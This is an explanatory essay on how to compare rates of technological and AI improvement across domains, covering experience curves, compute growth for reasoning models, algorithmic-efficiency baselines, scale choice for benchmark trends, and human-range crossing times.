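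Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy show that the company has already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She may be right, but the public estimate of 1.9 isn't enough to establish it. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its policy. To settle the matter, Anthropic would need to specify which tests it uses, which years it uses as the reference period, and how it estimates what progress would have been without AI.

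## Should improvement be counted per year or per unit of effort?

Counting improvement per year shows how soon a capability is likely to arrive, while counting it per unit of effort shows how much each extra unit of work achieves. The two measures can rank domains in opposite orders. Because a young field starts from a low baseline of total effort, that total can double within months, while the next doubling in an old field may take decades. The young field can therefore have the steeper yearly curve even if its effort achieves no more.

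### Moore's form and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of Intel famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more generally, for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage a year. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing in 1936, proposed instead that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output (everything made so far) doubles. Let c be the cost of one unit, t the time in years, x the cumulative output, and B, m and w constants:

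- Moore's form: c = B · e^(−mt)
- Wright's law: c = B · x^(−w)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The percentage fall per doubling, 1 − 2^(−w), is the *learning rate*. If the learning rate is L and cumulative output doubles d times a year, then:

yearly fall in cost = 1 − (1 − L)^d

With a learning rate of 20%, the yearly fall depends on how often output doubles:

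| Cumulative output doubles every | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 36% |
| 1 year | 20% |
| 2 years | 11% |
| 7 years | 3% |

Young technologies tend to be near the top of this table because they have so little past output to double. Suppose a factory with a 20% learning rate makes 1,000 units every year. Its cumulative output doubles in the second year, so its unit cost falls by 20%. In the third year, cumulative output grows by only half, and the unit cost falls by 12%. In the tenth year, it falls by about 3%.

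Early on, the product does become 20% cheaper in a year, but anyone who projects that rate forward assumes the factory will keep doubling its cumulative output every year.

### Products that change places

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated both rates for 51 products. The table converts the estimates for six of these products into percentages, with ranks in brackets.

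| Product | Fall per year | Cumulative output doubles every | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% (1) | 1.2 years | 44% (2) |
| Laser diodes | 25% (2) | 10 months | 17% (5) |
| Solar panels | 11% (3) | 2.2 years | 23% (4) |
| Ethanolamine, a chemical | 6% (4) | 8.7 years | 40% (3) |
| Wind turbines | 4% (5) | 1.9 years | 5% (6) |
| Milk | 2% (6) | 99 years | 83% (1) |

Laser diodes became cheaper about four times as fast per year as ethanolamine, but ethanolamine's price fell more with each doubling of output. Transistors rank near the top on both measures. The two rates don't always match the formula exactly, because the researchers estimated them separately and output grew erratically for some products.

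Milk's first place deserves little trust. Its series measures performance instead of cost and covers 78 years, in which cumulative output less than doubled, so the 83% is an extrapolation. It also depends on a guess about output before the records begin, which Lafond and colleagues made by dividing the first recorded year's output by its yearly growth rate. For a product that starts at 1,000 units a year, this gives 10,000 earlier units if output grew by 10% a year and 100,000 if it grew by 1%. The correction makes cumulative output grow more slowly, which inflates the learning rate of slow-growing products. Leaving out earlier output would cause the opposite error, because an industry would seem to start from almost nothing in the first year of data.

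### Which form predicts better?

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next, a method called *hindcasting*. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's form close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

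Wright's law also had only a slight advantage in the study of 51 products, even though the researchers gave it the true future output. A real forecaster would have to predict output too, which would add to the error.

The two forms perform so similarly because output usually grows exponentially as well. If cumulative output grows at a rate r, then x is proportional to e^(rt), and Wright's law becomes:

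c = constant × e^(−wrt)

This is Moore's form with m = wr, as the economist Sahal pointed out in 1979. Nagy and colleagues found that the relationship held closely across their 62 technologies. Even when yearly output varies a lot, cumulative output is much smoother because it adds up all the earlier years. As a result, we can't tell from the data whether costs fell because time passed or because people made more units.

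The difference would matter if output growth changed. If solar panel production suddenly began to grow faster, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall faster, while Moore's form would predict that they would keep falling at the same rate.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested Moore's form alone. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 with statistically significant improvement. From six years of data at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. Their model treats each year's change in the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus a random shock. Two kinds of error then build up, because shocks accumulate and because six years of data give only a rough estimate of the trend. The average squared error grows roughly in proportion to:

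τ + τ²/m

Here τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, which was 5 in most of the tests. The second term is larger than the first when τ is greater than m, so with m = 5, errors in the estimated trend account for most of the forecast error beyond five years.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Under the fitted relationship, if a technology's log cost falls by 0.1 a year, its cost typically deviates from its trend by about 10% in a given year. If log cost falls by 0.5 a year, the deviation is typically a factor of about 1.5. The fastest-improving domains in a ranking may therefore have the least certain rates.

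The errors go in both directions. In Farmer and Lafond's data, progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons. But the 2024 review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a test on six energy technologies in which experts and both formulas tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

### Choosing what to count as effort

A year is the same length in every domain, but effort could mean units produced, money spent or patents filed. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) compared trends in 28 technological domains. An exponential in time fitted all 28 well, accounting for more than 70% of the variation in the logarithm of performance in each. With patents as the measure of effort, Wright's law accounted for less than half of that variation in 9 domains. The estimated gain per unit of effort also changed with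 the measure of effort, while the yearly rate did not.

In an earlier version of the paper, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) concluded that Moore's form better describes long-term change across many designs, and that Wright's law may suit a single design made in one factory. This favours yearly rates for comparing whole domains, although they used patents as an imperfect substitute for effort, which may have biased the result against Wright's law.

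Yearly rates also allow very broad comparisons. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patent data to estimate them for 1,757 domains. According to ITIF (2020), the estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 288.8% for one kind of network software, and more than 60% of the domains are below 12.5%. Nearly all of these rates are predictions, since, according to MIT News, an earlier study had measured only 30 domains directly. The rates also don't show how much work went into each domain.

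### A wartime test

To separate the effects of time and experience, researchers need cases where output rose and then fell. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found them in American military production during the Second World War. Ford's M-20 armoured car went into production in May 1943, reached 400 units a month by September and had dropped far below that by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling even as monthly output declined.

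War also reduces the problem of reverse causality. In peacetime, higher output can lower costs, but lower costs can also raise output because lower prices attract buyers. Military needs largely determined demand in wartime, so prices had less effect on output.

The researchers used 152 monthly series on labour productivity, cost data on more than 500 products, and price indices. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a trend over time, which could include ideas from other industries. The effect of experience varied greatly between products. The result suggests that neither formula is complete, and that a surge of effort can speed up progress but does not account for all of it.

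### Reasoning models and a small base of compute

In AI, the closest equivalent of cumulative output is often *compute*, the total calculation used to train a model. Reasoning models are trained partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives feedback on its answers. At first, this stage used very little compute compared with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the new method was "early on the scaling curve and therefore can make big gains quickly".

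Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *How far can reasoning models scale?* explains why such growth could not last. OpenAI's o3 came out four months after o1 and used about ten times as much compute, almost certainly for reasoning training. At that pace, reasoning compute would grow 1,000-fold in a year, while total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. But reasoning training is part of total training, so it can't grow faster than the total for long.

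The smaller the initial gap between reasoning compute and total training compute, the sooner growth in reasoning compute must slow. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model comparable to o1, took about 6 × 10²³ operations. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶, at least about 170 times as many. If reasoning compute grows 1,000-fold a year and total training compute grows fourfold, a 170-fold gap closes in about 11 months, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of "perhaps within a year".

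After that, the yearly rate of improvement could fall sharply even if each doubling of compute achieved as much as before. Growing 1,000-fold in a year takes about ten doublings, while growing fourfold takes only two, so progress from this source would drop to a fifth of its old yearly rate.

Later work offers some evidence on how large a share of compute reasoning training could take. Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that AI companies were still concentrating on increasing reinforcement-learning compute, which they credited with major gains. In small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. If larger models follow the same pattern, the share can keep rising for a while, but much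 more slowly than in the early months. We can't tell from these results whether the growth rates have converged as Epoch AI expected.

Equal doublings may not bring equal gains, either. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted performance against compute with an S-shaped curve and found that different training methods level off at different heights. Fits to the early part of training closely predicted the later part, although the early part of an S-curve is often not enough to predict the rest. But the model and training data were fixed, so such predictions may not work for a whole industry that keeps changing both.

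Capabilities can also improve without much more training compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large gains over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to a new training method instead. A chart of progress against training compute would show such a gain as a sudden jump.

### Exponential progress or none, from the same models

Better methods let developers train equally good models with less compute. Researchers measure this improvement by how many times as much compute an older method would need to match a newer one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) shows that the growth of this multiple can depend entirely on which older method is used as the reference.

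Researchers compared Transformers, the design behind modern language models, with LSTMs, an older kind of network. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach one level of accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as models get larger.

Now suppose a company trains the same modern design three years in a row, with much more compute each time. The design is a *mixture of experts*, which uses only part of its network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while its advantage over a dense Transformer, which uses the whole network, would stay at 2. If the first advantage starts at 100:

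| Year | Compute an LSTM would need | Compute a dense Transformer would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 2 | 163 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 3 | 266 times as much | 2 times as much |

Efficiency grows exponentially when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against dense Transformers. Both columns are correct, but the company has invented nothing since the first year. The LSTM column grows only because the company has moved to a scale where LSTMs perform even worse relative to Transformers.

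Gains in algorithmic efficiency raise the same problem as Moore's form and Wright's law. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more as compute grows. The compute behind notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so efficiency gains that seem to come with time may come from larger compute budgets.

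The exact split is uncertain because the largest Transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated from them to far larger training runs. Their main point about the reference depends much less on extrapolation, because the gap between 7.9 and 29 appeared within the experiments. Anyone who compares efficiency gains in two domains should therefore use the same reference method and the same range of compute for both.

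### When nobody publishes spending by domain

Suppose scores in two domains both rise by 3 log-odds in a year. If cumulative spending doubled in the first and grew tenfold in the second, the gain per doubling of spending was 3 in the first and only 0.9 in the second. Without the spending figures, we can't tell whether a steep rise came from tasks that were easy to improve on or from heavy spending. We also can't predict which rise would slow more if budgets stopped growing.

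Estimates of compute don't fill the gap. For DeepSeek-R1, Epoch AI put reasoning training at about 20% of the cost of pre-training. For R1-Zero, a closely related model, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* gives 3.75%. The models aren't identical, but a fivefold difference shows how uncertain estimates of effort can be, even for a company that discloses more than most. Total effort also includes failed experiments and writing training problems, which aren't part of the final training run.

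Some developers publish progress against effort. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) plots scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, against the cumulative cost of reinforcement learning. The larger of its two models improved from 58.4 to 72.6. The report divides the cost into generating answers (43.8%), training on them (43.5%) and grading them (12.7%), but this doesn't show how much went to coding.

Even complete records of effort might not settle the question, because a single pre-training run can improve a model at mathematics, programming and law at the same time, and there is no unique way to divide the effort among them. Counting the whole run towards every domain would overstate the effort each one took, and counting it towards none would make the later, specialised training look too effective. A fair comparison therefore has to begin with yearly rates and adjust for effort only where developers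 have published it.

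## How can rates of improvement be compared fairly across domains?

To compare rates of improvement fairly, we need to time each domain over the same stretch of a scale that means the same thing in all of them. We often can't be sure that a scale meets this condition, so we also have to check how much the answer depends on the scale. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. State the question. To find out how fast systems are learning, measure how long they take to cross a given stretch of ability. To find out how soon people can stop checking their work, measure how fast failures disappear. If practical effect is what matters, count finished jobs, hours or money.
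2. Choose a unit with the same meaning in each domain. Log-odds and doublings of task length are better candidates than multiples of a score, which a low start inflates.
3. Compare the domains over the same stretch of the scale. We rarely know whether a step near the bottom equals a step near the top, and we don't need to know if both domains climb the same steps.
4. Use time windows of equal length and comparable systems. If one domain's scores include unreleased models and another's don't, the first may seem faster for that reason alone.
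5. Report intervals for rates and ranks, and pull the noisiest estimates towards the average.
6. Repeat the comparison on other reasonable scales, and keep only the conclusions that survive.

Steps 3 and 4 can conflict, because two domains may cross the same stretch in different years. If AI as a whole was improving faster in one of those years, the domain that crossed that year had an advantage.

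### Pulling noisy estimates towards the average

Domains with small tests tend to fill both the top and the bottom of a ranking, because chance affects them most. *Partial pooling* reduces this problem by combining each domain's own rate with the average rate of all the domains:

pooled rate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × average rate, where w = T² / (T² + SE²)

T is the typical spread of the true rates across domains, and SE is the standard error of the domain's own rate. Noisier measurements get a smaller weight w.

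Suppose domains gain 3 log-odds a year on average and T is 1. A domain with a small test appears to gain 6, with a standard error of 2. Its weight is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so its pooled rate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. A domain with a large test gains 4.5, with a standard error of 0.5. Its weight is 0.8, so its pooled rate is 4.2, which is higher than the first domain's.

Pooling can hide a truly exceptional rate of improvement in a domain with a small test, so it is best to publish the original rates next to the pooled ones.

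### Nine times as steep, or about as fast?

Two invented domains, again called A and B, have these scores at the start of four successive quarters:

| Quarter | A | A in log-odds | B | B in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −4.60 | 20% | −1.39 |
| 2 | 4% | −3.18 | 45% | −0.20 |
| 3 | 14% | −1.82 | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 40% | −0.41 | 90% | 2.20 |

A's score grew by a factor of 40, about nine times B's factor of 4.5, but most of A's growth happened at scores below B's starting point. The only range of scores that both domains crossed is 20% to 40%.

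A went from 14% to 40% in the last interval, a gain of 1.41 in log-odds. If it rose steadily in log-odds, it passed 20% after gaining 0.43, or 0.30 of the way through, so going from 20% to 40% took the remaining 0.70 of a quarter. B started at 20% and gained 1.19 in its first interval. It needed 0.98 to reach 40%, which took 0.83 of a quarter. By this *matched-level comparison*, A is about 1.2 times as fast as B (0.83/0.70).

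The table shows A's speed divided by B's on other scales, first over all four scores and then over the matched stretch. The two lopsided curves are the ones that made steady scores on a single test seem to speed up or slow down.

| Scale | All four scores | From 20% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Bell curve | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Curve that nears 100% slowly | 0.59 | 1.09 |
| Curve that leaves 0% slowly | 1.68 | 1.24 |
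| Percentage points | 0.56 | 1.04 |

When we use all four scores, A could be from about half as fast as B to 1.7 times as fast. Over the matched stretch, the range narrows to 1.04 to 1.24 times as fast. The choice of scale matters less there because both domains cover the same distance on any scale. We need a scale only to estimate when A passed 20% and when B passed 40%. Monthly scores would narrow the range further.

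Even the small lead may be due to chance. If each test has 100 tasks, the 95% interval for A's relative speed runs from about 0.6 to 2.5. This rules out a ninefold difference in speed over this stretch, but doesn't show which domain improved faster. Each test would need about 1,700 tasks to show that A was faster.

For someone who cares about remaining failures, though, B improved faster. B's failures fell from 80% to 10%, halving once a quarter on average. A's fell from 99% to 60%, a pace at which halving takes about four quarters.

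The method also discards most of the data. It uses one interval from each domain, and A's came two quarters after B's. If A's latest score had been 14%, the two domains would have had no range of scores in common. Comparing them would then have required an easier test for A's systems or a harder one for B's.

### If one test is more discriminating

The result of 1.2 also assumes that a rise from 20% to 40% represents the same gain in ability on both tests. On the ECI, a gain in ability is the gain in log-odds divided by the test's discrimination. If A's test is twice as discriminating as B's, A needed only half as much extra ability to cross the stretch:

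| A's discrimination divided by B's | A's speed divided by B's |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 |

B becomes the faster domain once A's test is more than about 1.2 times as discriminating as B's. This difference is realistic, given the 1.5-fold gap between newer and older benchmarks on the ECI.

Giving the same systems both tests doesn't fully solve the problem of measuring discrimination. If a new model beats its predecessor by 2 log-odds on A's test and by 1 on B's, A's test may be twice as discriminating, or the model may have improved twice as much at A. The ECI avoids this ambiguity by assuming that a single general capability underlies every score. That is reasonable for an overall index, but it rules out differences in the rate of improvement between domains, which are what we are trying to measure.

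To compare rates of improvement fairly across domains, we would need outside information about what a step on each test means. Researchers have tried three workarounds: using only the order of scores, timing how long machines take to cross the human range, and calibrating tests by how many people can answer each question.

### Comparing trends without a scale

Education researchers in the United States faced a similar problem in the 2000s. State tests and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) showed pupils improving at different rates. Reports usually compared changes in the percentage of pupils who reached a pass mark. Ho (2007), in *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests*, likened this to comparing the heights of two children on pogo sticks.

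The number of pupils who cross a pass mark depends on how many were just below it. On the national reading test for fourth-graders, Arizona's trend from 2003 to 2005 ranged from a 1-point rise to a 2-point fall, depending on which of three pass marks one used.

*Metric-Free Measures of Test Score Trends and Gaps with Policy-Relevant Examples* (Ho and Haertel, 2006) instead recommends measures that stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. One is P, the probability that a randomly chosen pupil from the later year outscores a randomly chosen pupil from the earlier year. If three pupils score 10, 20 and 30 in the first year and three others score 15, 35 and 45 in the second, the second-year pupil scores higher in 7 of the 9 possible pairs, so P is 78%. Squaring every score would change the averages but not P, because the same pupil in each pair would still score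 higher.

To make the results easier to average, Ho converts P to a distance:

V = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a position on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. V is how far apart the centers of two such curves must be to produce P. V is zero when P is 50%, which means no overall improvement.

Ho compared 82 pairs of state and national trends. The average V was 0.115 (a P of about 53.2%) on the state tests and 0.031 (about 50.9%) on the national test. The state trend was more positive in 62 of the pairs. Since the measure hardly depends on the scale, the discrepancy must come mainly from something else, such as differences in content or motivation, or schools concentrating on what the state test covers.

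Ho warned against treating any one trend as the true one. Even without the pogo sticks, the children may differ in height because they aren't twins. The same caution applies to AI benchmarks because companies train for some more than others.

Ho (2009), in *A Nonparametric Framework for Comparing Trends and Gaps Across Tests*, extended the method to gaps between groups and changes in those gaps. Such changes can depend heavily on the scale. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, examined the reading gap between black and white American children in two large surveys. Plausible rescalings that kept the children in the same order reversed the gap's growth in one survey and greatly reduced that growth in the early school years in the other. *Test Score Gaps Before, During, and Between the School Years* (2018) likewise attributes many disagreements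 about how such gaps grow to the design and scaling of tests.

#### Applying it to AI

To use P for AI, one could treat models as the pupils. For each domain, P would be the chance that a random model from this year outscores a random model from last year on the same test. This works only while the two years' scores overlap. If every new model beats every old one, P is 100% and V is infinite, whether the improvement was small or large. Recent progress has been so fast that a comparison of leading models would often produce this result.

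P also depends on how much models vary. The same improvement gives a lower P in a domain where some companies are far ahead of others than in one where they are close together.

Treating tasks as the pupils doesn't help if the tasks are pass/fail. Counting ties as half a win, the formula becomes:

P = 50% + (final score − baseline) / 2

P is then 69.5% for A and 85% for B, which only restates the percentage-point gain. Partial credit would make the measure more informative.

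#### Scaling scores by what happens later

Bond and Lang also tried giving scores a practical meaning. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, they replaced each score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. The gap seemed to grow rapidly in the early school years, but it was roughly constant after they corrected for measurement error.

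Researchers might compare AI progress across domains by converting each score into the hours of human work that systems with that score save. This would put domains in the same practical unit, but it would require data on real use, which don't exist yet for a new model. Researchers would also have to keep updating the conversion, because the time a system saves depends on the software around it and the skill of the people using it.

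### How long do machines take to cross the human range?

The time machines take to go from beginner to expert level is another way to compare domains. Like P, it doesn't depend on the spacing of the scale, only on the dates when machines passed the two levels. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has estimated this time for several tasks:

| Task | Human range | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
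| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| ImageNet, a test of recognising images | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

The dates are less certain than they look. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts from 1957, when a program may have had a rating of about 800, but that figure comes from a chart without sources. The paper's end date is 2006, when the best program's rating passed the best human rating. With an end date of 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, the crossing would have taken 40 years. AI Impacts rejects the earlier date because winning a match doesn't prove that the computer was stronger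 overall.

Early records are poor for other games too. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) could say only that programs had passed beginner level by 1987. For draughts, Grace (2020) gives a range of dates and a crossing time of at least 33 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) starts its estimate at about the game's release, because programs could play at an untrained person's level almost immediately.

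#### Human ranges differ in width

A crossing time depends on both the gap between human beginners and experts and how fast machines improve. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. If a robot's speed at both distances rose by 20% a year, it would go from a mediocre runner's speed to the fastest runners' speed in just under 4 years for the sprint and about 7.6 years for the mile.

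The choice of beginner could have changed the measured time for AI to cross the human range on ImageNet. The test counts an image as correctly labelled if the right category is among five guesses. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five volunteers scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. AlexNet, an image-recognition program, passed the median in 2012 with 84.7%. Three years later, another program narrowly beat the better of two trained annotators, who scored 94.9%. If AI Impacts had used the best volunteer as its beginner instead of the median, the crossing would have started later, because AlexNet scored below 89%.

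Even a narrow range can take a long time to cross. Programs that look for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, started just below expert level but took about ten years to reach it, according to Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

These crossings also happened in different eras. Programs started climbing the chess range in 1957, long before the computers and methods that made the ImageNet crossing possible existed. The difference between 49 years and 3 years could reflect the task, the era, the width of the range or all three.

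Margondai and colleagues compare more recent cases and find that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or better in one to two years, on tasks such as graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. But "well below expert" isn't a fixed starting point, and a list of successes leaves out domains where AI hasn't reached expert level, such as household robotics, where robots succeed at only 12% of real tasks. A fair comparison would include such domains and give their time to expert level as "more than" the time that has already passed.

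### Calibrating tests on the world's population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose a human scale with regular steps instead of two endpoints. They define a question's level by the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly:

level = −log_B(p)

Here p is that share and B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, a question that 1 person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and one that 1 in 100 can answer is at level 2. A system that moves from level 1 to level 2 in both mathematics and law would have passed the same milestone in each, relative to people.

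Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the researchers estimated p. They took questions with known human success rates from sources such as PISA and TIMSS, two international school tests, and ICAR, a set of reasoning tests. They described the people who took each test to a language model, which estimated how the whole world would do. A language model also graded each question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention or knowledge, using an existing set of rubrics.

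To check the estimates, Romero and colleagues gave language models one subgroup's results and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's own rate. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The predictions correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse.

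These checks cover only extrapolation from part of a sample to the whole sample. Extrapolating from the sample to the world is a much larger step, and nobody can check it without testing people missing from the existing data. The researchers also warn that language models have Western biases and that errors grow with cultural distance.

The project's clearest result for growth comparisons is that the old rubric levels were not equal steps. The researchers estimated how much rarer success becomes among people with each extra level:

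| Kind of demand | Fall in the share of people who succeed, per level |
|---|---|
| Volume of material | 32-fold |
| Attention | 17-fold |
| Metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) | 6.7-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1-fold |
| Comprehension and expression | Almost none |

On a logarithmic scale, one level of volume equals about 2.1 levels of knowledge. If a system rose one level a year in both, a chart of the original levels would show equal progress, but the system would be climbing the human scale about twice as fast in volume as in knowledge. A rise of two levels in comprehension would barely move it up that scale. For social understanding, higher-level questions seemed easier for people, which Romero and colleagues attribute to too few examples.

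A question that few people can answer is also not necessarily difficult. Few people can recall the tax rules of a small country, because few have ever read them, but a language model may have learned them from its training text. Rapid growth on this scale could therefore mean that a domain consists of obscure facts. The scale also stops at the limit of human ability. With a base of 10 and a world population of about 8 billion, a question that only one person can answer is just below level 10, and questions that nobody can answer have no finite level.

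### When no common unit exists

Some pairs of domains may have no common unit of ability. AI Impacts notes that cognitive ability has many dimensions and that there is no good overall metric for comparing different kinds of minds. Without a common unit, the question of whether AI is improving faster at poetry or at chess may have no answer, even with perfect data.

We can still compare each domain with its own past. In log-odds, A gained 1.42, 1.36 and 1.41 in its three intervals and B gained 1.19, 1.20 and 1.20, so both were improving steadily. Each test's discrimination doesn't affect this conclusion, because it changes every gain on the test by the same factor. But the conclusion depends on the shape of the scale, since on the bell curve A's gains are 0.58, 0.67 and 0.83, which looks like acceleration.

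Another option is to give the date when a system first meets a practical standard in each domain, such as code that reviewers accept without changes or translations that a court will accept. These dates show when people in each field could start relying on the system, not which domain is improving faster, so the standards don't have to be equally hard.
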